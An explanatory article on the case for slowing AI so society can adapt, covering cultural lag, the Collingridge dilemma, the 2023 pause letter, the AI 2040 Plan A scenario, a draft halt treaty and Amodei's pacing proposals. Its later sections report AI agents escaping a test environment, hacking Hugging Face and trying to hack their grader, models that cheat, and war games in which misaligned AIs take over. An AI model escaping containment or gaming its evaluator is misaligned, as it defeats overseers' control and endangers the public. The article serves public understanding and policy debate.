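# Rapid Technological Transitions and the Case for Slowing AI So That Society Can Adapt

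## What a rapid transition is and what slowing AI could mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change work, education and government faster than earlier technologies did. Railways, electricity and the computer each took decades to change the economy. Some researchers, company leaders and campaigners expect AI to bring changes of that size within a few years, or even one, and they want companies or governments to slow it deliberately. They argue that very capable AI could be dangerous in itself, and that people, firms and governments need time to adjust even to a technology that works as its makers intended. Opponents reply that delay would also do harm, or that AI will spread slowly enough without intervention.

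### From invention to adaptation

An invention is a new device or method that works, perhaps only in a laboratory. It becomes a product when someone offers it in a form that others can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, firm or state to start using that product. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population or economy as a result of those decisions. Adaptation is the changes in skills, jobs, habits, laws and institutions by which a society adjusts to the technology.

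With the smartphone, these steps were years apart. IBM sold a touchscreen phone with email and a calendar in 1994, but few people bought one. Apple's iPhone, which most people would recognise as a modern smartphone, came out in 2007. Customers made the adoption decisions by buying smartphones, and within about a decade most American adults had one. Adaptation is still going on. Legislators had to write rules about using phones while driving, employers had to decide whether staff should answer messages at night, and France didn't ban phones from its primary and lower secondary schools until 2018.

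A transition is rapid, in the sense that matters for AI, when a technology spreads faster than society adapts to it. A technology that spreads slowly can still overwhelm institutions that take a generation to change, while a video game can reach a hundred million people in months and require almost no response from courts and parliaments. AI is harder to adapt to because it keeps changing while people adjust. A school that wrote rules for chatbots in 2023 has since had to deal with AI agents that can complete a whole assignment.

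### Cultural lag, future shock and the dilemma of control

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn named this gap cultural lag. One part of a culture changes before the parts that depend on it, and the encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* quotes his word for the period in between, "maladjustment". Ogburn measured the lag from the date when material conditions change to the date when customs and laws catch up. One of his simple examples was American forests. While wood was plentiful and people were few, felling trees freely did little harm. In the decades after the Civil War, population and industry grew enough to make conservation necessary, but no serious policy began before about 1904. Ogburn put the lag at a quarter of a century or more.

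Ogburn's most detailed case was injury at work. Powered machines maimed far more people than hand tools had, yet an injured American worker usually had to sue the employer for compensation. A commission in Illinois found that only 53% of those who received compensation got it within two years. Germany had workmen's compensation, which pays the injured without a lawsuit, in 1884, and most American states followed after 1910. *William Fielding Ogburn*, an article on his work, calls such adjustments "social inventions", and an early review of his book, *Social Change*, lists compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws among them.

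American legislators already had a working German law to copy, so ignorance does not explain their delay. Ogburn blamed other obstacles. Many state legislatures met only every two years. Workers needed the law, but society as a whole had to act, and the cost would fall on others. People also defend old institutions because they value them. Extra time would give legislatures a chance to meet, but it would not by itself change who pays.

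Ogburn acknowledged that a lag is hard to measure. Nobody can name the year when American industry became dangerous enough to need compensation laws, and a reformer's proposal does not prove that society is behind. He also allowed that a society might adapt before a technology changed, given a great deal of planning and foresight. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, restated the problem for AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree.

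Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) shifted the focus from institutions to individuals. Toffler, an American writer, had coined the phrase in 1965 by analogy with culture shock, the confusion of a traveller in a country where familiar cues no longer work. Future shock is the same confusion at home, caused by "too much change in too short a time". While Ogburn had compared how fast different parts of society change, Toffler compared how fast people's surroundings change with how fast people can respond. He complained that research on change looked at where it leads and ignored how fast it happens, although the rate has effects of its own. If a town loses its coal mine over thirty years, the miners can retire as it winds down, but if the mine closes within a year, they all need new work at once.

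The book's medical argument is weaker. Toffler called future shock a real sickness but conceded that no medical index listed it, and where he lacked hard data, he openly relied on anecdote and informed opinion. The critic Ted Gioia, in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, objects that the upheavals of the 1960s came from people, not machines. This objection weakens Toffler's account of that decade more than his distinction between the speed of a change and its direction.

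Ogburn and Toffler described what happens when adjustment comes late. David Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, explained why early adjustment is difficult. A government could easily redirect a young technology, but it knows too little about the harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this later difficulty to people and institutions arranging their affairs around the technology, after which those with a stake in it obstruct controls. For example, a city that has built its suburbs around the car cannot easily reduce its dependence on cars.

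Scholars still argue over this dilemma of control. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* denies that it is a true dilemma, while Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, reinterpret it as a question about who is accountable for innovation. Collingridge himself advised governments to worry less about forecasting and to prefer decisions they can reverse, so that they can still correct a technology after it has spread.

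### What there is to slow

Most proposals for slowing AI depend on a few facts about compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Governments can count and restrict these chips far more easily than they can restrict ideas, because chips are physical objects and few firms can make the best ones. Companies divide their compute between developing new models and serving customers, so a rule can limit development without restricting service to customers.

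A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability that exists at the time. In March 2023 the frontier was OpenAI's GPT-4, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. Because the frontier moves, a law that names a fixed level of capability and a law that applies to "the frontier" will cover different models within a year or two.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then build the next. The concern is that development could keep accelerating. If one generation takes twelve months to develop and each new model doubles the speed of research, the next generation takes six months, the one after that takes three, and the whole series takes less than two years, however many generations it has. Some steps, such as building data centres and waiting for experiments to finish, would not speed up so neatly, so the example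 illustrates the mechanism but is not a forecast. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this loop was starting across the industry.

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed of AI progress. It is called a pause if the development of more capable models stops for a time, and pacing if development continues at a limited rate. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) also included halting one category of work until its safety is well established, and less direct methods such as cutting general AI funding or moving researchers from risky projects to other work. A proposal has to specify what it would slow: improvements in model capability, the release of models, or their use in the economy.

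Slowing capability means that the most powerful models improve less quickly, for instance because a government limits the compute that companies may use for development. This is the only kind of slowdown that addresses dangers inside the company, since a model can escape its developers' control before any customer uses it. It also postpones any harm from future models, including job losses. But existing models would keep spreading through offices and schools, so a country could go through years of disruption even if development stopped completely.

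Delaying a release means withholding a finished model from the public for a while, or giving only selected users access at first. This mainly reduces misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud and help with biological weapons. Banks, hospitals and software makers could use the time to fix weaknesses before attackers get the model. But the developer can still use the model to build a better one, so recursive self-improvement can continue in private, and the public then knows less about how far it has gone.

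Employers, professions and public bodies decide how AI is used in the economy more than developers do. A legislature could tax AI that replaces workers, or require a doctor's or judge's signature on certain decisions. Such rules most directly address unemployment and the strain on schools, courts and public offices, because people lose their jobs when an employer starts using a model, regardless of when a developer trained it. The rules offer no protection against a model that its developers cannot control, and they do little about criminals, who would ignore them.

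### Time for society and time for engineers

Slowing AI can only give a society time to adapt, and someone then has to use that time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as adjusting other parts of society to reduce harm, while taking as given which AI capabilities exist and how they spread. It classes limits on development or release separately, as "capability-modifying interventions". How well a society can use the extra time depends on its resilience, which *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) takes to be the ability of communities to cope with outside stresses. The same paper notes that AI can supply some of the means of coping, such as stronger cyber defence, so slower progress may also delay tools that would help people adapt.

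Engineers want time for a different purpose: to work on alignment, the problem of getting a model to act as its developers intend, and on safeguards against misuse. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Adaptation involves far more people, from workers who retrain to judges who settle new kinds of dispute, and in Ogburn's examples it took decades. The two needs can also conflict, because engineers can study a model before its release, but the public can hardly learn to live with one it has never used.

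Proposals to slow AI often provide time both for society to adapt and for researchers to develop safety methods, because slower growth in capability gives both groups longer to work. The two goals also depend on each other. New labour laws would do little good if developers lost control of their models, and even good safety methods need institutions that can make companies apply them.

The best-known early proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published in March 2023. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared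 safety protocols, with independent audits. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of compute, legal liability for harm and institutions able to handle economic and political disruption, and it ended with the hope of giving "society a chance to adapt". The pause was meant to limit only capability, so existing models could stay in use, and the signatories said that they did not want to halt AI development in general.

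A six-month pause might be long enough to draft a protocol. Setting up regulators and passing liability laws usually takes longer, and the letter set no timetable for either. Amodei later objected that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense", because the models of that time were too weak to teach engineers much about aligning stronger ones. This is the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, in which too little is known about a technology to control it well. The objection concerns what engineers could have learned and doesn't address whether schools and legislatures could have used those months.

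### The proposals in order

The Future of Life Institute published its letter on 22 March 2023, but no coordinated pause followed. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Semafor described as a call for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause. In the plan's scenario, the two countries delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost every intellectual task, from 2030 to 2040. Amodei's first essay, which called for pacing AI without halting it, appeared on 12 September 2026, and Day (2026) covered it that day in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*. On 29 September President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside audits, as Rugaber, Weissert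 and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared on 30 November and outlined legislation that includes speed limits on recursive self-improvement. The same day, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic was delaying one of its own training runs.

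## The case for a decade-long slowdown under an international agreement

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, is the most detailed plan for a long slowdown. Four of its six authors, including Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, had worked on *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast that ended with either human extinction or a few people holding power permanently. The new scenario also runs year by year, but it is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Kokotajlo told the legal affairs site Lawfare that it "assumes the government does what we recommend". In the scenario, the United States and China make a verified deal that holds back superintelligence until 2040.

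In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo argued for delay because it "gives society more time to prepare", and Larsen hoped to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". They worry more about other dangers than about whether society can adapt, though. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo ranked job loss fourth among five dangers of superintelligence, behind loss of control, concentration of power and a third world war, and ahead of misuse by terrorists and criminals. This ranking helps explain why the authors accept economic growth that would be hard for anyone to adapt to.

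### How the deal would run

In the scenario, AI is the leading issue in the 2028 American election, and the United States makes its deal with China in 2029. Both countries declare where their AI chips are and let each other inspect them. Companies stop training new models for about six months while engineers install monitoring equipment. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, published on Astral Codex Ten, explains that companies then resume training under a ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same rate. Alexander contributed some text to the scenario, so his account is sympathetic to it.

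Under Plan A, AI reaches the level of the best human experts in nearly every profession in the mid-2030s. Without the deal, it would have done so in 2030. Governments then pause progress for a second time, and huge numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment until researchers are confident enough to go further. Plan A therefore mostly slows progress, but it also pauses it twice.

Each country would regulate its own companies throughout the slowdown. Kokotajlo says the misreading that bothers him most is that he wants a global regulator. He expects governments to watch one another's AI research and to complain, bargain and threaten when something frightens them. Other countries with AI programmes or a role in making chips would join within a year or two.

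The authors chose ten years partly because it is a round number, though Kokotajlo says their modelling pointed to something similar. Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer than that. International agreements tend to lapse. A government might hide a small share of its chips and, after somewhat more than a decade, build a dangerous AI with them. Chips and algorithms also improve every year, and once a university's computers can train such an AI, nobody could police a ban. He adds that a long delay would leave people exposed to other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, that AI might help prevent.

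Kokotajlo would change the date depending on circumstances. He would lengthen the second pause if alignment research went badly, or if society had become too chaotic and people were frightened. He would shorten it if AIs looked safe and the next American administration had already signalled that it planned to abandon the pause.

### Time, transparency and diffusion

The first of Plan A's four principles is to buy time by forbidding companies to let AI models automate AI research at full speed. Kokotajlo wants AI capabilities to improve at roughly the pace of the past couple of decades, without the acceleration that recursive self-improvement could bring. He considers this the most important part of the plan.

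The second principle is total research transparency. Data centres that train models would publish logs of their work, including the design of each model and the methods used to align it, while those that serve customers would stay private. Companies would also keep their model weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) secret, so that a terrorist using a model could not strip out its safeguards. With the logs public, outside scientists could look for faults, a company's rivals would have an incentive to point them out, and anyone could check what values a developer had trained into its AI.

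Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. He distrusts monthly audits because a company could do a great deal between visits. He also thinks total transparency is probably the part of the plan that governments are least likely to accept. If they did accept it, legislators could see a new capability coming before it reached the market, which would help society adapt by easing the early half of Collingridge's dilemma.

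Broad diffusion, the third principle, means that companies in many countries reach similar levels of capability. Kokotajlo expects this to follow largely from the first two principles, since rivals can catch up when nobody is racing ahead and everyone publishes their methods. He complains that AI companies are automating their own research before other work, when he thinks the world would be better off if they automated it last. Of the four principles, broad diffusion does the most to help society adapt, because people can only get used to AI they can use, and under Plan A the public would not be years behind the laboratories.

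### Why the plan has to be reversible

If Plan A collapsed, the transition could be faster than if nobody had slowed down, because the plan lets companies go on building data centres and the speed of AI research depends heavily on compute. In Kokotajlo's illustration, the deal begins in 2029, when the leading company is a year away from superintelligence. If the deal collapses in 2033, when the world has far more chips, the company might get there in a month, even without counting what researchers have learned in the meantime. He thinks a renewed race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as the original one.

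The fourth principle, reversibility, is meant to prevent this. If the deal fails, the two countries should return to roughly the compute they had before it. The proposal includes two ways to ensure that each side can destroy the other's new chips. Manufacturers could build in a kill switch that stops each country's chips from working unless they keep receiving a code from the other country. Or each country could put its new data centres abroad, where its rival could bomb them without attacking the owner's home territory. In the scenario, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada, though Kokotajlo would accept any willing hosts.

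In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. A country that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own in return, so it might tolerate a violation to save its economy. Kokotajlo answers that the losses are meant to be severe, so that governments would destroy data centres only over something they fear even more. They could settle other disputes, such as those over tariffs, through ordinary diplomacy. But he concedes that if a country resumed the race with a fairly convincing safety case, the others might do nothing and hope for the best.

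Reversal would also do more harm each year as more of the economy came to depend on AI. Kokotajlo sees this as a strength, because both countries would have more to lose by leaving the deal, but it would also make each more reluctant to punish the other for cheating. For ordinary people, reversal could be a disaster. By the later 2030s in the scenario, AIs and robots produce most goods and few Americans have jobs. A government that destroyed most of the chips would force its citizens to readjust to life without AI, perhaps within weeks. Collingridge had advised governments to choose technologies they could reverse. Plan A follows that advice, but it cannot prevent people from coming to depend on the new data centres.

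Davidson's alternative is to restrict new data centres and allow algorithms to improve. If that deal broke down, companies would still need time to build more compute, so the renewed race would start more slowly. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable variant, but he prefers his own for three main reasons:

- Governments can destroy a chip, but they cannot uninvent an algorithm.
- A new kind of model is more likely to defeat existing alignment methods than extra copies of a familiar one.
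- Some safe designs may need ten times as much compute as unsafe ones, and a world with plenty of chips could afford them.

Kokotajlo's case is based on safety. Davidson's version may be better for helping society adapt, because a shortage of chips would limit how many AI workers employers could use.

### What the slow path would feel like

By 2032–33 in the scenario, GDP is growing by about 85% a year. At that rate an economy doubles in less than fourteen months, compared with more than twenty-three years at 3% annual growth. Growth is this fast because the workforce can multiply. An expert-level AI can do what a skilled person does, faster and more cheaply, and the number of AIs grows as fast as factories can make chips and robots, which Kokotajlo puts at one or two doublings a year. AIs take only desk jobs at first, and robots later let them do physical work. Once AIs outnumber human workers,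 the economy grows roughly as fast as the number of AIs. In a footnote to the scenario, which a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's announcement, the authors estimate that the average person becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s, a gain that would take almost 180 years at 3% a year.

Governments in the scenario find such growth alarming and restrict it with a cap-and-trade scheme for compute and robots. Each government fixes the total number of permits, and firms that want more can buy them from firms that need fewer. Production of robots and compute can grow no more than fourfold a year under the cap, which limits the economy to doubling about once a year. In 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots, and a permit for one costs around $200,000. If the government sold every permit at that price, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each American.

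One purpose of the cap is to preserve the balance of power. Alexander points out that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America would gain a ninefold economic advantage in ten years. The participating countries also confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, where they can all monitor it. Permits might eventually cover home computers and games consoles. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if production of consumer hardware were on track to roughly double, governments might have to cap it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them.

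The permits help pay for a citizens' dividend, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. According to Astral Codex Ten, it starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for a steep fall in prices. Most people need it, because only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Robots put up new apartment buildings, and goods are cheap. Kokotajlo expects people to welcome the wealth, but he also expects existing political factions to fall apart and new ideologies, some devised by AIs, to replace old ones.

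When 80,000 Hours' interviewer asked whether people could keep up with this pace, Kokotajlo replied that social progress "is limited by the humans who are only thinking at 1x speed", while AIs might think a hundred times faster. Society would therefore change much more slowly than the growth figures suggest. He added that people would be consulting fast AI assistants all day, so the true speed would lie somewhere in between. He expected the period to be "very bewildering and scary".

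His remark is only partly reassuring. Slow human thinking may delay changes in religion, family life or law, but it does not stop an employer from replacing a department with AI. Ogburn's cultural lag would widen, because robot factories would speed up material change while customs and laws still changed at a human pace. In the scenario, the share of Americans in work falls from 62% in 2027 to 8% about ten years later. Someone who was forty at the start would lose their job long before retirement, with little chance of finding another.

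The dividend would replace that person's income but not their bargaining power. Kokotajlo fears that governments will care less about citizens who are "just mouths to feed", and he hopes that transparency and AI tools for informing voters will help people keep their influence. The longer timetable would give them some chances to use it. Americans would elect five Congresses between 2030 and 2039, but might not elect even one during a year-long race. Plan A would still be a rapid transition, probably the fastest in history, and Kokotajlo would welcome something more cautious if governments could manage it.

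All of this depends on a growth forecast that most economists reject. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* acknowledges that the mainstream forecast is much closer to today's 3% growth. If the economists are right, the caps on robots would hardly matter and a slowdown would mainly postpone useful inventions, as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected. Another commenter wanted more detail on what governments should do if recursive self-improvement stalls. Alexander concedes that he is wrong about everything if AI is only going to produce a few impressive inventions in the 2040s.

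### A complete halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, wants governments to go further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which the researchers think might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council and press other countries to join, using sanctions if necessary.

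The draft limits how much computation a company may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Companies could train freely below 10²² FLOP. They would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and anything larger would be illegal. The upper limit is about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would enforce these bans partly through interviews and whistleblowers. People could keep using existing AI.

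Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of a halt. The world would forgo useful AI, industry and investors would lose money, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might leak secrets, and enforcement powers could help authoritarian governments. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. They add that a halt would prevent mass unemployment caused by AI, so people who do not fear extinction might support one.

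Considering adaptation alone, a halt looks better than Plan A, because schools and employers could write rules for a technology that stayed more or less the same. Kokotajlo guesses that if AI progress had stopped completely in July 2026, existing models would still have brought an "internet-scale transformation" over the next twenty years, as businesses found uses for them and built software around them. Most adults have already lived through one change of that size, but no society has seen its economy double every year.

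The scenario includes a version of a halt called Plan S, for "shut it all down", which allows existing models but no new ones. Kokotajlo objects mainly because he fears that such an agreement would eventually break down and the race would resume at full speed. A secret project would also have more time to overtake the open projects, which would no longer be advancing. And the world would lose the benefits of expert-level AI, which he thinks humans could probably control. A halt may not avoid the problem of accumulated compute either. Scher and colleagues would track new chips as factories made them, so chips could accumulate under their treaty unless governments also limited production. Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if he came to believe that countries could keep such an agreement for decades.

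### Whether the deal would hold

Permits would be difficult to divide. If governments shared them out by population, China would receive about four times as many as the United States. Dividing them by existing industrial robots would also favour China, while dividing them by existing compute would favour the United States. Negotiators would have to agree on what counts as a robot, and American workers might demand strict limits years before the scenario introduces them in 2032. Kokotajlo answers partly that the permits are not among the plan's core principles, so governments could make the main deal without them. On the wider terms, the scenario gives China access to American algorithms and lets the United States keep its lead in compute, but he has no strong view about who should concede what and is happy for diplomats to change the balance.

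Richard Ngo argues in *Selective optimism* that domestic concerns may drive each country's AI policy more than rivalry does. Kokotajlo largely agrees. He now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it, since China would take the request more seriously and Americans would benefit sooner. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a different domestic problem, that the government may just take over the AI companies if voters are angry at them and politicians compete to offer the simplest remedy. The reader could not find this possibility among the scenario's branches. Nationalisation might make a deal with China easier to enforce, but it would concentrate control of AI in one government, which the plan's third principle is supposed to prevent.

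The AI Futures Project has tested its ideas in about 100 war games, in which participants play governments, companies and the AIs themselves. Around ten began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A, and those went much better on average. But in roughly two of them, the countries restricted compute without research transparency and learned little about alignment. A new American administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. In another game the American president became a dictator. The participants were guessing how leaders would behave, so the games are weak evidence about how likely each outcome is, but they do show how a ten-year plan could fail if an election brings in a government that abandons it.

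Kokotajlo worries even more that regulators will approve a dangerous AI by mistake, particularly in the first years, when they have little experience. His second-biggest worry is that the deal will break down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan that has nothing to do with AI. The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at between 5% and 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and he compares the plan to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Together, these figures imply a chance of about 4% to 17% that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe under it. He recommends the plan because he thinks the other ways of building superintelligence are worse.

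## The case for pacing AI without stopping it

Dario Amodei shares Kokotajlo's fear of recursive self-improvement, but he wants companies to slow the training of new models rather than stop it, and he thinks they can start before the United States and China agree on anything. He argued for this in his two essays on pacing, in September and November 2026. As Anthropic's chief executive, he can test his proposals at his own company, which could gain or lose a great deal if they become law.

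### What changed his mind

Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 because that year's models could do so little. They could not act coherently on their own, let alone deceive people or break into computers. He likens alignment research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models act on their own and sometimes cheat, and he calls them a "gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

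Two developments in 2026 persuaded Dario Amodei that companies should slow down as well as spend more on safety. AI began to improve much faster around the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of models. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) describes this incident as central to his September essay.

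By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could turn the whole internet into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that current agents can misbehave as a group. The forecast is less certain because it depends on capabilities continuing to grow faster than safeguards.

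### Why he would not stop

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In the second essay, he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed it could be built safely. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a long delay would mean more deaths.

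His point about authoritarian states is a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but a weaker one against a verified agreement under which China would stop too. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project proposes that American companies pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Diplomats would then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

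Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, so he would slow down for many years.

### Three steps and five principles

The September essay proposes three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order. In the first step, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists with roughly the access of an employee. These evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Bank supervisors already work among bank staff in a similar way. Amodei puts this step first because a company has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

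Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei warns that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance. In the meantime, he would keep export controls on chips, and he welcomes a hotline that the United States and China have set up for reporting AI incidents.

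In November he added five principles for American legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model whenever they began to train it or to use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block a training run or a release that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
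4. A waiting period would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.
5. The government would be able to slow the frontier as a whole.

In June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and asked for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration that would test models and could block their release. He thought stricter rules might become necessary once AI resembled nuclear material more than aircraft, but he advised governments to wait for evidence before imposing them. By November, he wanted governments to be able to block training inside AI companies as well.

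Johnson (2026) explains in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that governments could apply the fifth principle in two ways. They could limit the compute that companies use for research and development, or block models that pass a certain level of capability until safeguards catch up. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because a company could then earn the right to proceed by making its models safer. He suggests that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when to block a model.

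Lifland prefers the compute limit. He supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models, but he expects endless disputes over its use because researchers cannot yet measure a model's risks reliably. An inspector can count chips without judging whether a model is safe. But a compute limit would slow a careful company as much as a reckless one, so it would lack the incentive Amodei values.

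### How a waiting period would work

Companies have used AI in AI research for years, often for dull work such as writing code to filter data or speeding up the arithmetic on their chips. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor, which would build another, with no human taking part in the process or understanding it. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement and thinks no company should attempt it. A law against all AI help with AI research would also forbid the dull work, so he needed a limit somewhere between the two.

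He proposes a delay after a company finishes a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, the company could not use that model to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could later lengthen the period substantially. Researchers could still use older models, and the rule's wording would let them use the new one to study alignment or fix security flaws. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's comparison with "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that absorbs neutrons to keep a chain reaction from running away.

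Suppose again that one generation of models takes twelve months to develop and that each new model doubles the speed of research. Without a waiting period, the next two generations take six months and three months. If researchers must wait two months before using each new model, they do a sixth of the work on the next generation at the old speed, then finish the rest in five months with the new model's help. That generation takes seven months instead of six, and the one after it takes four instead of three.

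Each two-month wait delays progress by only one month, because the older model is half as fast as the new one. This is why Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day wait to delay superintelligence by only about four months in all. The delay would be shorter if the two models were closer in ability. But the wait matters more as progress speeds up, since an extra month lengthens a six-month generation by a sixth and a three-month generation by a third. If a generation took less than two months, a company would finish each model before it was allowed to use the previous one.

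Regulators would have to decide what counts as "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could improve a model in many small steps, none large enough to count, so regulators would need to measure progress over several updates. They would also have to distinguish capability work from safety work, which is difficult because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it better at research. Embedded evaluators could watch for both problems, which is another reason Amodei wants them in place early.

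### How much of this is about adaptation

Amodei explains at length what engineers would learn from a slowdown. He then says in one sentence that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that pacing would allow more time for public deliberation. He doesn't list the decisions the public should make or estimate how long they would take. His five principles for legislation cover dangerous models but not employment, schools or courts.

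The June essay discusses adaptation in more detail, but it relies on other policies. Amodei thinks policy can help most by "buying us time", which here means slowing job losses rather than the improvement of models. He suggests insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and grants for training. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, the government might have to pay a large part of the population an income, funded for example by taxes on the companies that profit. He would accept some economic inefficiency in return.

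He does not want to slow the use of AI everywhere. New drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through American and European regulators, and he wants those agencies to prepare for many more discoveries by accepting computer simulations in place of some tests. His proposed testing law would let the government block a model only if it posed a risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could make those dangers worse. A model that was safe in these respects could be sold even if it threatened to put most of the country's accountants out of work.

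The waiting period would help society adapt only indirectly, by slowing research and so postponing more disruptive models. A company could still sell a new model in the meantime, so customers might be using it before the company's own researchers could use it to build its successor. This would be a small step towards Kokotajlo's wish that companies automate AI research last.

### The employees' letter and the other companies

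Support for pacing had grown inside the companies before Amodei's essays. In July 2026 their employees published an open letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI research might soon be automated and that capabilities could then advance beyond anyone's ability to control them. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research. They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down, but did not ask them to do so immediately.

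In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter as companies. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories blamed the lack of a slowdown on competition, which pressures each company and country not to slow down unless the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to.

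Some signatories cared more about adaptation than the joint statement suggests. Shengjia Zhao of Meta added a comment that AI was progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for". Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote that AI might advance far faster than societies and states could adapt. Edward Hughes, chief scientist of the company Inherent, argued that people need time to understand what happens when many of them use advanced AI together, which no developer can find out by testing a model in isolation.

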